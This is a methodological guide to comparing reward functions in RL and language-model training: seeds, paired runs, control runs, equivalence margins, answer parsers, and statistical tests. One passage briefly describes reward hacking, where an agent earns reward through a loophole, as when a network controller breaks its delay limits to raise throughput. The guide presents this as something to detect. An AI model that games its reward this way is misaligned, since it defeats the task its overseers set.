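Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different optimisation methods. Generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score uses far less KL than reinforcement learning does for a similar gain, although the two methods look much more alike when compared at the same score on the small reward model. Two rewards are easier to compare when the training algorithm is the same, but some of the problem remains, because a reward for bullet points could move an agent far from its starting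 model without improving its answers. KL is also a result of training, so comparing agents at the same KL removes any part of the reward's effect that comes from moving the agent further from its starting model.

Later work has tested the curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, although a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the gain over the starting model is at most

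σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL distance, M the number of comparisons, p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ the spread of true quality. With p = 1, the logarithm is 7.6 for 1,000 comparisons and 12.2 for 100,000. At a KL distance of 4 the limit is therefore 2.8σ for both datasets, but at 15 it is 3.9σ for the smaller one and 4.9σ for the larger one. Two reward models can look equivalent simply because the agents have not moved far enough for the difference to show. In experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, the square-root-and-logarithm form fitted well, but Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted the starting model's answers and did not train agents with reinforcement learning.

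Comparing the rewards at several distances avoids relying on just one. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* compared its two algorithms this way, varying the penalty and plotting the score against the final KL distance. Saving agents at several points during training takes less compute than varying the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the two approaches gave the same curve, because a stronger penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, but they caution that this may depend on their settings.

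Matching agents on task score suits a team that has a fixed quality target and wants to know which reward reaches it with less compute or fewer side effects. If two agents both solve 80% of problems, the team can compare how long their answers are or how many training steps they needed. Some runs may never reach the target, and leaving them out would favour whichever reward fails more often. The questions used to decide when an agent has reached 80% also shouldn't be used for the other measurements, since the agent may have reached the target on those questions partly by luck.

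### Rankings of rewards across training settings

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) provides the most extensive evidence on training settings. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

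Each reward function in the study consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues allowed nine values for each number and removed the reward functions that obviously reward the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of every action, and repeated this under different settings. They then ranked the reward functions by the true score that the agents collected over all of training.

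They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of rewards, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The last column converts tau to the share of pairs that agree, ignoring ties.

| Settings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
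| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |

Knowing that reward A beats reward B under one of these settings is barely better than a coin flip for predicting which is better under another. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by experts. Tau was 0.25 for PPO and A2C, which are closely related, and ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 for the other five pairs.

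Some of this disagreement must be noise, because ten agents give only a rough average and a repeat under identical settings would not reproduce the ranking perfectly. The table of correlations includes no such repeat for comparison. But noise cannot explain all of it. Booth and colleagues took a reward whose results differed greatly between two discount factors and trained 1,000 more agents under each. The average score was between 4,965 and 20,234 at a discount factor of 0.99 and between 86,653 and 101,922 at 0.8. They also tested whether the best reward for one setting beat the top three from another, and it did in 16 of 18 comparisons.

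An extreme result can shrink when the experiment is repeated. In the first ten runs, one reward scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. In 30 more runs, the averages were roughly 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was real but about half as large as it first appeared, which is expected when the most extreme case is picked out of many.

In a second experiment, 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, designed a reward for the same task. Of these, 22 tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on all the rewards these 22 people had tried, using three algorithms with standard settings. They concluded that 15 of the 22 people (68%) had overfitted, meaning they had fitted the reward too closely to the settings they happened to use.

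The 68% overfitting rate is probably too high. An expert counted as overfitting if any discarded reward beat the submitted one under any of the three algorithms by at least 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, an average of only 4 steps per episode out of a possible 200. For an expert who had tried four rewards, this meant comparing three discarded rewards under three algorithms, and any of those nine comparisons could go against the submitted reward by chance. The paper's formal definition of overfitting also requires the submitted reward to be better under the expert's own settings, but the test did not check this.

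The study uses only one small gridworld, and it scores agents on how fast they learn as well as how well they perform after training. It shows that rankings of reward functions can depend almost entirely on the settings, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

### Evidence from larger systems

Whether a reward helps can depend on the task. Wang and colleagues found that hand-written bonuses raised success from 2.3% to 100% on the larger key-and-door grid, but lowered it from 27.2% to 17.7% on a task with four connected rooms. They also trained agents with every combination of five reward functions and five seeds. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance on the key-and-door grid and 7% on the one-legged robot, although the second estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0 to 63%).

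For language models, the clearest evidence comes from training with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and the gains on Qwen mostly vanished on newer competition problems. Someone who tested only the Qwen model might therefore conclude that it hardly matters whether the reward tracks correctness. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama, and found only marginal gains for a version of the same Qwen model already trained to follow instructions. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random and other uninformative rewards helped a Llama model, but only on two types of task.

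Researchers disagree about the cause. Qwen's training data may have included the benchmark, since Qwen could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Other proposed causes are the training algorithm and the strength of the starting model.

To isolate the effect of the starting model, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo2, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. In 16 pairs of runs, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With a different set of stored answers, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. Models with equal starting accuracy can also improve by different amounts. Two other versions both began at 3.5%, and with rewards for correct answers their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

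These language-model studies show that the difference between the same two rewards can be large for one model and small for another, though none of them ranks thousands of rewards as Booth and colleagues did.

### Claims about one setting and claims about many

An experimenter who has tested one setting should name it in the claim: "With GRPO, this starting model, 500 updates and eight learning rates tried per arm, reward A scored higher than reward B." To make a claim about the rewards in general, the experimenter needs to test several settings, which should be sampled from those people would use.

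*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) judges each reward by its average over three algorithms, six learning rates, three levels of random exploration and ten seeds, for a total of 540 agents per reward. Averaging guards against a result that depends on one lucky configuration, but it gives sensible learning rates no more weight than ones nobody would use.

Settings then play the same role as seeds do in a claim about a single setting. Suppose an experimenter samples *c* settings and trains *n* independent runs per arm in each. The variance of the estimated average difference is

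σ²(setting)/c + 2σ²(run)/(c·n),

where σ(setting) measures how much the true difference varies between settings. Suppose it is 4 points and the run-to-run standard deviation is 3.2 points. Training 24 runs per arm in one setting gives a standard error of 4.1 points for the general claim. Spreading the same 48 runs over six settings reduces it to 1.9.

An average of zero can also occur when a reward helps in half the settings and hurts in the other half, so researchers should report the result for each setting next to the average. Researchers who can test only one setting can still make a sound claim about that setting.

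### Choosing the primary outcome and the margin

The primary outcome should be whatever would change the decision. If a company wants to know whether AI ratings can replace human ratings, the outcome might be the share of customer questions that the agent resolves. It should not be the score from either reward function, because each agent was trained to raise the score from its own.

The margin depends on the costs and savings. Suppose AI ratings would save the company $300,000 in the first year, switching would cost $90,000, and each percentage point of resolved questions is worth $100,000. A loss of 2.1 points would cancel the net saving of $210,000, so the margin can't be more than 2.1 points. If the company wants to keep at least half of the net saving, the margin is about 1 point. If the new reward saved nothing and still cost $90,000 to introduce, the company would need to show that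 it is better by more than 0.9 points, not just that it is no worse.

Harm needs its own limit on how large an increase is acceptable. If an agent gives two million answers a year and the company would accept at most 20 additional dangerous ones, the limit is 0.001 percentage points. No ordinary benchmark could detect such a small change. The company could test prompts that are especially likely to produce dangerous answers, or it could admit that it doesn't know whether the increase is within the limit. It should not raise the limit to 1 percentage point just because the benchmark can detect a change of that size.

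If teams set the margin by what their experiments can detect, a team with noisy results would choose a wider margin than a team with precise results, and would find it easier to declare two reward functions equivalent. If the right margin is 1 point but the available runs can only detect differences of at least 5 points, the team needs more runs or a better measurement, or it has to accept that the result will probably be inconclusive.

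Without figures for costs, a team can roughly judge a margin by how much the old reward improved the agent. If the improvement was 10 points, a margin of 6 would allow the new reward to lose more than half of it. Small losses also add up. After five replacements, each up to 1 point worse than the last, the agent could be 5 points worse, so a team that changes its reward often should keep comparing new rewards with the original.

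### When only a loss matters

The company in the example would be happy if AI ratings were better than human ones, so it only needs to rule out a loss larger than its margin. A one-sided "not worse than" margin is right for this. For the eight runs in the earlier table, the interval for reward A minus reward B was −1.5 to 9.5 points. If A is the cheaper new reward and the margin is 3 points, the data rule out an unacceptable loss, because the interval stays above −3. They do not show that the two rewards are equivalent, because the interval extends past 3.

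A researcher who claims that a detail of the reward makes no difference needs to set limits on both gains and losses, because an unexpected gain would refute the claim just as a loss would. Limits in both directions are also needed for outcomes where either a rise or a fall can be a problem, such as how often an agent refuses requests. The researcher has to decide whether to limit one direction or both before seeing the results, because after a gain of five points it is easy to decide that only losses mattered.

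## Setting up the training runs: pairing and control runs

The training runs should make the reward function the only systematic difference between the two arms. The basic layout has five steps:

1. Load every run from the same saved starting model.
2. Use one version of the code, and keep all the settings in a file that differs between the arms on one line, the reward.
3. Give both arms the same prompts in the same order and the same budget, in whatever unit the research question calls for.
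4. Train the arms side by side. If there are too few machines, train one agent from each arm, then the next pair, and swap machines between the arms.
5. Score all the finished agents together, with one version of the evaluation program.

If every run with reward A finishes in March and every run with reward B in April, a software update at the end of March affects only the B runs. Alternating runs with A and B spreads such changes over both.

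*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* follows most of this layout. Its team trained a Greek language model with four different rewards in parallel, on identical hardware, with the same seed and data order. On the day of the final evaluation, they regenerated all 5,156 of the starting model's answers and got identical text, so they could safely compare the new agents with the old figures.

### What else changes with the reward

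Changing the reward often involves changing other settings too. Mao and colleagues compared rewards for correct answers with coin-flip rewards, but also set the weight of a term tied to the reference model to 0 in one arm and 0.01 in the other. They disclose this difference, which probably explains little of a gap of tens of points but could matter for a gap of two. Comparing the two settings files line by line takes a minute and catches this kind of change.

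The answer parser, the code that finds the final answer in the agent's text, is harder to check because it may be inside the reward function. The Greek team's parser followed English conventions, so it read 17.500, the Greek way of writing seventeen and a half thousand, as 17.5. Six answers used this style, and the parser marked five of them wrong although they were correct. The team noticed only when they reviewed the code for use as a reward. Another of their parsers took the last option the agent mentioned as its answer, which penalised agents for explaining why the other options were wrong and created a false difference of 29.8 points on one test. Experimenters can check for such errors by running both arms' parsers on the same stored answers and reading every answer on which they disagree.

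Length limits can change what an agent learns from a reward. In the Greek study, about 90% of answers hit the 1,024-token limit before finishing. Unfinished answers earned nothing for correctness, so training improved only formatting and finishing within the limit, and the team raised the limit to 1,536. Limits also affect evaluation scores. The original model scored 20.8 with a limit of 1,536 tokens and 77.2 with a limit of 4,096. Experimenters should record the share of unfinished answers in each arm throughout training. If one reward encourages longer answers and its agents hit a shared limit more often, the report should describe this as part of the reward's effect at that limit.

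The prompt template is the fixed text around each question, including hidden markers that switch features on or off. A default setting in the Greek team's software turned off the model's written reasoning, and four processors ran for four hours, producing the wrong kind of answer without any error message. The team caught the problem because only 1.1% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 24% previously for the same model. It helps to print the complete text that each arm sends to the model, and to reproduce a known result before measuring anything new.

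Changing the reward can also change the effective learning rate, or how far the agent moves per step, even at the same learning-rate setting. Suppose an agent has a 13.5% chance of answering any question correctly. In groups of four answers, a right-or-wrong reward gives all four the same score 56% of the time, and the prompt then gives GRPO no training signal. A coin-flip reward does this only 12.5% of the time, so the agent trained on it gets updates from about twice as many prompts. Logging the share of such groups, the size of the updates and the distance from the starting model will show the difference. Whether to compensate depends on whether the experiment is meant to compare the rewards under fixed settings or with settings retuned for each.

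Part of a reward can also fail without raising an error. In a pilot run, the Greek team's software didn't pass the language instruction to the reward function, so the part of the reward for obeying it was always zero, and that arm tested a different reward from the one intended. Logging each part of the reward separately exposes the problem within a few steps.

### Paired runs

Paired runs are two runs, one from each arm, that share as much of their randomness as possible. They can share their initial weights, data order, evaluation questions and the random numbers used for sampling answers. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends drawing a new seed for each pair and using it for both runs.

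If a seed is lucky for both rewards, the luck cancels when the experimenter subtracts one score from the other. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where σ_A and σ_B are the run-to-run standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between paired scores. With both standard deviations at 3.2 points, the difference has a standard deviation of 4.5 points if ρ is 0 and 3.2 points if ρ is 0.5, so fewer runs are needed. (*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* gives σ_A + σ_B as the standard deviation without pairing, which is too large. For independent runs, the variances add.)

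*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which studies a simulated economy, points out that pairing makes the comparison more precise only if the results of paired runs are positively correlated. If the correlation is zero, pairing makes no difference, and if it is negative, pairing makes the comparison less precise. A negative correlation could arise if starting with hard questions helps agents that receive partial credit but hinders agents that receive none. The paired analysis is valid in all three cases.

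In reinforcement learning, the pairing weakens as training goes on because each agent generates its own training data. At the first step, both agents have the same weights, so the same random numbers produce the same answers. The two rewards score these answers differently, so the updates make the agents slightly different. If the agents now have a 0.1% chance of choosing a different token at each position, there is a 39% chance that they diverge somewhere in a 500-token answer, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. Soon the two agents are learning from different texts, although they still get the same questions in the same order.

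Careless use of random numbers breaks the pairing even sooner. If both runs draw from the same long sequence and one agent writes a longer answer, that run uses more numbers, and every later draw no longer matches the other run's. Giving each answer its own seed, derived from the run's seed, the training step and the answer's position in the group, avoids this.

The remaining correlation can be calculated from the pairs' final scores, but the runs must be paired by seed. The table of eight runs in the first section lists each arm's scores from lowest to highest, so pairing them by column would give a correlation of 0.99 only because of the sorting.

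Sharing more between paired runs doesn't guarantee a useful correlation between their scores. In Mao and colleagues' experiment with stored answers, both agents in a pair trained on the same answers with the same coin-flip rewards throughout, but their final scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with one set of answers and 0.02 with the other. The agents in each pair started from different models but had the same reward, so applying two rewards to one model may give a higher correlation. The estimates are also imprecise, since with 16 pairs a rough 95% interval around 0.13 runs from −0.4 to 0.6. Experimenters should still pair their runs because it takes almost no extra effort, but they shouldn't plan on a large benefit until they have measured one.

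### The same-reward control

A same-reward control trains two groups of agents on the same reward and analyses them as if the rewards were different. Any difference between the groups comes from chance or a fault in the procedure.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the team had built five more sets of training data in an attempt to raise the model's accuracy in Greek. Then they retrained one configuration twice, changing only the seed, which set the adapter's initial weights and the order of the data. (An adapter is a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the rest of the model stays fixed.)

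| Seed | Accuracy | Logic score | Requested answer line missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The accuracy scores span 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or training recipe the team had seen between single runs. The team withdrew five conclusions it had already written down. One of its ideas was to select training examples with well-structured reasoning, but a random selection of the same size scored within half a point.

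Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The runs also used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so this estimate may not apply to reinforcement learning. The team still used 7.7 points as the threshold in their later reinforcement learning experiment and claimed no improvement when accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 points.

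The amount of noise also depends on the outcome measured. Across the same three seeds, the length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, and the reasoning was always in Greek. A same-reward control therefore has to measure the primary outcome of the actual comparison.

The control needs no extra training if one arm already has enough runs, because the experimenter can split those runs into two groups in every possible way. For example, of Mao and colleagues' eight coin-flip runs described in the first section, four averaged about 70% and the other four about 10%. There are 35 ways to split eight runs into two groups of four. One split puts all the good runs in the same group, which gives a gap of about 60 points between the group averages, and another 16 give gaps of about 30 points. In this setting, two four-run arms trained with the same reward would therefore differ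 by about 30 points or more nearly half the time.

### A planted difference

An experiment that finds no difference may have been unable to detect one. To test this, the experimenter can introduce a known difference and check whether the procedure detects it.

The simplest version tests only the measurement. If the margin is 3 points, the experimenter replaces correct answers with wrong ones in the stored answers of one group of agents until accuracy is exactly 3 points lower. If the evaluation does not detect this drop, for instance because the parser misreads many answers or an AI judge is too lenient, it could not have detected a real loss of that size either.

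The experimenter can test the whole experiment by deliberately introducing a difference in training, such as reversing the reward for a fixed share of answers or training one arm on less data. The effect on the trained agents is not known in advance, so someone has to estimate it once from many runs. That effect should be close to the margin, because a procedure that detects a 30-point loss may still miss a 3-point one.

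Mao and colleagues ran an experiment on early training that also shows why five pairs of runs can be too few. For the first 50 steps, one arm was rewarded for correct answers and the other for wrong answers. Both arms then received coin-flip rewards for 450 steps. On average, the first arm gained 28.0 points and the second lost 7.7, but the p-value for this 35.7-point gap was 0.25. Agents in the first arm finished anywhere between 1% and 90.5%. With that much variation and only five pairs, a finding of "no significant difference" between two rewards in the same setting would be very weak evidence about whether the rewards differ.

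### The random-reward control

An agent can improve during training for reasons unrelated to what its reward measures. For example, it may learn to finish its answers in time or to give its usual answer more consistently. A random-reward control trains one arm with rewards set by coin flips and keeps everything else the same. If that arm improves as much as the others, the gain did not depend on the content of the reward.

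The Greek team included an arm with random rewards and decided in advance to withdraw any result that this arm matched. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24.1% to 2.5% with a reward for correct, complete and properly formatted answers, but only to 22.1% with random rewards. Each arm had one run, but the share also fell to 5.6% and 2.8% in two other arms with the same formatting reward, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

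When the outcome is as variable as in Mao and colleagues' experiments, a single random-reward run is weak evidence, so the random-reward arm needs as many runs as the others.

Coin flips also produce more updates than a right-or-wrong reward if the agent is usually wrong, as calculated above. One remedy is to score each answer with the real reward and then shuffle the scores within the group. The same prompts then produce updates, and only the link between score and answer is broken. (Shuffled scores still contain some information, because they concentrate training on questions that the agent sometimes gets right.)

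### Why random rewards sometimes work

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues found that random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model also improved when they rewarded wrong answers or formatting alone.

Coin-flip rewards can have a lasting effect on an agent, even though the updates cancel out on average. They cancel because, for a given group of answers, any pattern of flips is as likely as the opposite pattern, which reverses every advantage. But each run gets only one sequence of flips, which can move the agent far from where it started. The average score can also change, because two opposite updates can both raise the score, just as a step left and a step right from the bottom of a valley both lead uphill.

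Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping is responsible. GRPO stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 50% can therefore rise to 60% before clipping applies, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This could favour the model's existing habits, such as Qwen's tendency to reason in the style of computer code.

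Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate an upper limit on this bias and argue that it is too small to teach the model anything. They argue that clipping makes the model's answers less varied, but that this alone doesn't make them better. Mao and colleagues' results also suggest that random rewards can raise scores without clipping. In one set of their experiments, no token left the range that clipping allows, yet five of the 15 runs with random rewards and groups of four gained more than 10 points, including one that rose from 16% to 85.5%.

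Contamination may also explain gains from random rewards. If the benchmark's problems were in a model's earlier training data, further training may only make it better at recalling the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* supports this explanation with newly generated arithmetic problems, on which rewards for correct answers produced steady gains and random rewards did not. But Chen and colleagues report gains for Llama and QwQ models as well, and Mao and colleagues found large gains on problems they had generated themselves. Their model had been trained on similar problems, so it may have learned the method, but it can't have memorised all the answers. Contamination probably explains part of the Qwen result but not every gain from random rewards.

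Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the model's current accuracy. When coin flips decide the rewards, a model that is usually right has fewer wrong answers rewarded because it writes fewer of them. If one answer in a group of four is wrong, the average number of wrong answers rewarded is 0.5, compared with 1.5 if three are wrong.

Mao and colleagues designed their experiment with stored answers to look beyond this account. The earlier and the later version of OLMo2 trained on the same answers with the same coin flips, so the number of rewarded mistakes was identical. Each version supplied one set of answers. Each row covers 16 runs, with accuracy in percent:

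| Answers written by | Version trained | Start | Mean at end | Median at end | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5 | 18.0 | 11.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5 | 27.2 | 19.0 | 57.0 |

When both versions trained on the earlier version's answers, the later version gained more on average, but the difference is far from established. Its 95% interval runs from −5.1 to 14.8 points, and the later version gained more in only six of the 16 pairs. When both trained on the later version's answers, the interval is 3.3 to 19.0 points, but the test Mao and colleagues had planned, which counts how many pairs favour each side, was not significant. They did find that the later version's scores moved more, up or down, when both trained on the earlier version's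 answers.

The choice of parser also matters here. After answering, the models often invented another question, and the main parser could pick up a number from it. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the invented question, the earlier version started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%, reversing their order. The earlier version then got worse with training, and the later one got better. Some of the apparent change in mathematical ability may be a change in how the models end their answers.

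None of these explanations is settled. *Checking the Checkers* points out that the studies use different prompts, clipping rules and models. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve the models and sometimes made them worse.

### More than one starting model, and every run

The effect of a reward depends on the starting model, even when the starting models are versions of the same model from different stages of training. Early in OLMo2's training, Mao and colleagues measured mean gains of 0.4 points with rewards for correct answers and 0.5 with rewards assigned by coin flip. At the end of its main training, the gains were 79.5 and 4.3 points, respectively. An experimenter who used only the early version would conclude that it makes no difference whether the reward depends on the answer.

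Versions that are close together can also give different results. Across twelve versions from the later stage of training, the mean effect of coin flips ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three. With eight runs per version, some of this range must be noise. A claim about rewards in general still requires testing several starting models, which serve the same purpose as the sampled settings discussed earlier.

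The best run is a poor guide to the average. Without the 80% run in the table, its group's average gain falls from 4.5 points to 0.4. Nine of the group's 16 runs finished below where they started. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random text, kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and again rewarded the model by coin flip. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, while the average run lost 3 points.

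Mao and colleagues often plot the best run because they want to know the highest score a model can reach. Comparing two rewards requires the average and every individual score, since the best score tends to rise with the number of runs. Mao and colleagues trained four agents per version with rewards for correct answers and eight with coin-flip rewards. If the two rewards had been equivalent, the best of those twelve agents would have had a two-in-three chance of coming from the coin-flip group.

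## Measuring how the trained agents differ

Once training is over, it is tempting to compare the agents by how much reward they earn. This is unfair, because training raised each agent's score on its own reward function. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to answer questions with two different rewards. The plain reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the other reward, the agent also states its confidence q, from 0 to 1, and receives

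c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with full confidence therefore scores −1, and a wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0. The accuracy and average penalty that Damani and colleagues report are enough to work out how each agent does under both rewards:

| | Average plain reward | Average reward with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on the plain reward | 0.630 | 0.26 |
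| Agent trained on the reward with confidence | 0.621 | 0.41 |

Each agent comes out ahead on its own training reward, so neither column can settle which agent is better.

The comparison needs an outcome that neither arm trained on, such as the share of resolved customer questions in the earlier example. When one reward is close to the goal itself, such as a reward for correct answers when the goal is correct answers, correctness is still the right outcome. The experimenter should then measure it on held-out questions with a separately written checker, so that agents don't benefit from having learned the training checker's quirks.

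The training reward is still worth recording because, if it keeps rising while the shared outcome falls, the agent may be reward hacking, which means earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a network controller that increases throughput by breaking its limits on delay, and recommends logging the real task measures separately from the reward.

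### Taking differences question by question

Every agent should face the same held-out questions or environments, with the same sampling settings. For each pair of runs, the experimenter subtracts the scores question by question and then averages the differences:

D_j = (1/m) Σᵢ (Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ).

Here Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ are the scores of the two agents in pair j on question i, and m is the number of questions. Each pair contributes one number, D_j, to the later statistics, however many questions there are. If the runs are not paired, each agent contributes its average score.

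Subtracting the two agents' overall averages would give the same D_j, but the individual differences show how precisely the test measures it. Suppose two agents answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 550, only A is right on 70, only B is right on 40, and both are wrong on the rest, so A scores 62% and B scores 59%. If each agent had answered a separate set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the 3-point gap would be 2.2 points. But they get the same result on 890 of the shared questions, so the gap depends only on the other 110, and the standard error is 1.0 point.

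A language model may also answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that this randomness usually adds more noise to a question-by-question comparison than the choice of questions does. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to be significantly different if the analysis compares only their overall scores. Comparing them problem by problem or averaging repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. These methods make the comparison between two particular agents more precise but don't reduce the variance between training runs.

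Similar questions should not count as separate evidence. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked models 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings. Kaplan counted these as 30 items rather than 180, because a model that answers one wording badly will probably answer the other five badly too.

Comparing scores by subject shows where the agents differ, which an overall score can hide. If agent A scores six points higher than agent B in algebra and six points lower in geometry, their overall scores will be the same on a test made up equally of algebra and geometry questions.

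### Subtracting the starting model's score

Researchers often report how much each agent improved over the starting model. If both arms share a starting model with score S, this makes no difference to the comparison:

(A − S) − (B − S) = A − B.

An error in the starting model's score, S, cancels out of the comparison between arms as long as both use the same measured value. If the experimenter measures the starting model separately for each arm, the two values will differ by chance and add noise to the comparison. The starting score still helps in interpreting the result, because a four-point gap between two agents that improved means something different from the same gap between two that got worse.

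With several starting models, the best design trains one copy of each with reward A and another with reward B, then takes the difference between the two copies' scores. For example, three starting models might score 30, 48 and 66 after training with reward A, and 27, 46 and 65 after training with reward B. The scores for each reward vary by more than 35 points, but the differences are 3, 2 and 1.

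If the arms had to use different starting models, the starting scores can help correct for the difference. Subtracting each model's starting score from its final score assumes that the full head start remains after training. If training brings every model to about 80%, a model that started at 40% will show a gain 10 points larger than one that started at 50%, regardless of the reward. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, recommend a regression that includes the starting score, which estimates from the data how much of the head start remains.

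### Significant in one arm but not in the other

A significant improvement over the starting model in only one arm does not show that the two rewards have different effects, although concluding that it does is a common mistake.

The eight runs from the first section averaged 62 with reward A and 58 with reward B. Suppose the starting model scores exactly 55.

| | Average gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
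| Reward A against the starting model | 7 | 0.03 |
| Reward B against the starting model | 3 | 0.10 |
| Reward A against reward B | 4 | 0.12 |

The reward A arm improved significantly over the starting model and the reward B arm did not, but a direct comparison of the two arms does not show a significant difference. Both arms would have improved significantly if the starting model had scored 52, and neither would have if it had scored 60. The gap between the arms is 4 points in all three cases, so whether only one arm shows a significant improvement depends on the starting model's score, which has nothing to do with that gap.

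If two rewards are equivalent, the tests are independent, and each arm has a probability P of showing a significant improvement, the chance that exactly one arm does so is 2P(1 − P). This chance is highest, at 50%, when P is one half. Bland and Altman simulated 10,000 medical trials with two identical treatments and a P of about 75%. Exactly one group improved significantly in 37.1% of the trials, while comparing the two groups directly gave a false positive in only 4.6%.

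They also describe a trial of an anti-ageing cream that received wide publicity because wrinkles improved significantly with the cream (p = 0.013) but not with the placebo (p = 0.11). The difference between the two groups was not significant. This mistake is widespread. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles that found it in about half of those whose design could lead to it.

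### Comparing everything the agents write

Any single outcome can miss an unexpected change, so it is useful to compare the agents' whole output as well. One option is the KL divergence, if the experimenter can read each agent's token probabilities. The experimenter samples answers from agent A and averages the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. Swapping the agents' roles can change the result. If A says yes 90% of the time and B says yes half the time, the divergence is 0.37 using A's answers and 0.51 after the swap.

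The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only the text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used it to check whether companies that run language models for customers had altered them. It starts from a kernel k, a function that measures the similarity of two answers:

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

Here a and a′ are two independent answers from agent A, and b and b′ are two from agent B, all to the same prompt. E is the average over many such draws. Many textbooks call the MMD as defined here the squared MMD. If the agents behave identically, answers from different agents are as similar as answers from the same agent, and the MMD is zero.

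Suppose k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. If A says yes 90% of the time and B says yes 50% of the time, two answers from A match 82% of the time, two answers from B match 50% of the time, and an answer from A matches one from B 50% of the time. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32.

Long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao, Liang and Guestrin measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions where their tokens match. To get a p-value, the experimenter shuffles the labels on the answers many times and checks how often the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is at least as large as in the original data.

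The choice of kernel determines what the test can detect. With a kernel that compares answers only by correctness, two agents with equal accuracy on every prompt have an MMD of zero, even if one is polite and the other is rude.

The token-matching test is very sensitive. With 25 prompts and an average of ten short answers per prompt, its median power was 77.4% against changes such as storing the model's weights at lower precision. When a model was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 updates, even with computer code as the training data and test prompts from Wikipedia.

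### Any two runs differ

A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test is so sensitive that it will nearly always detect a difference between two agents trained on the same reward with different seeds. A significant MMD between one agent trained on each reward is therefore almost no evidence that the rewards matter. The distance between agents trained on different rewards has to be larger than the distance between agents trained on the same reward.

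With four runs per arm, there are 16 distances between an A run and a B run, six between two A runs and six between two B runs. A simple measure of the reward's effect is

average A-to-B distance − ½(average A-to-A distance + average B-to-B distance).

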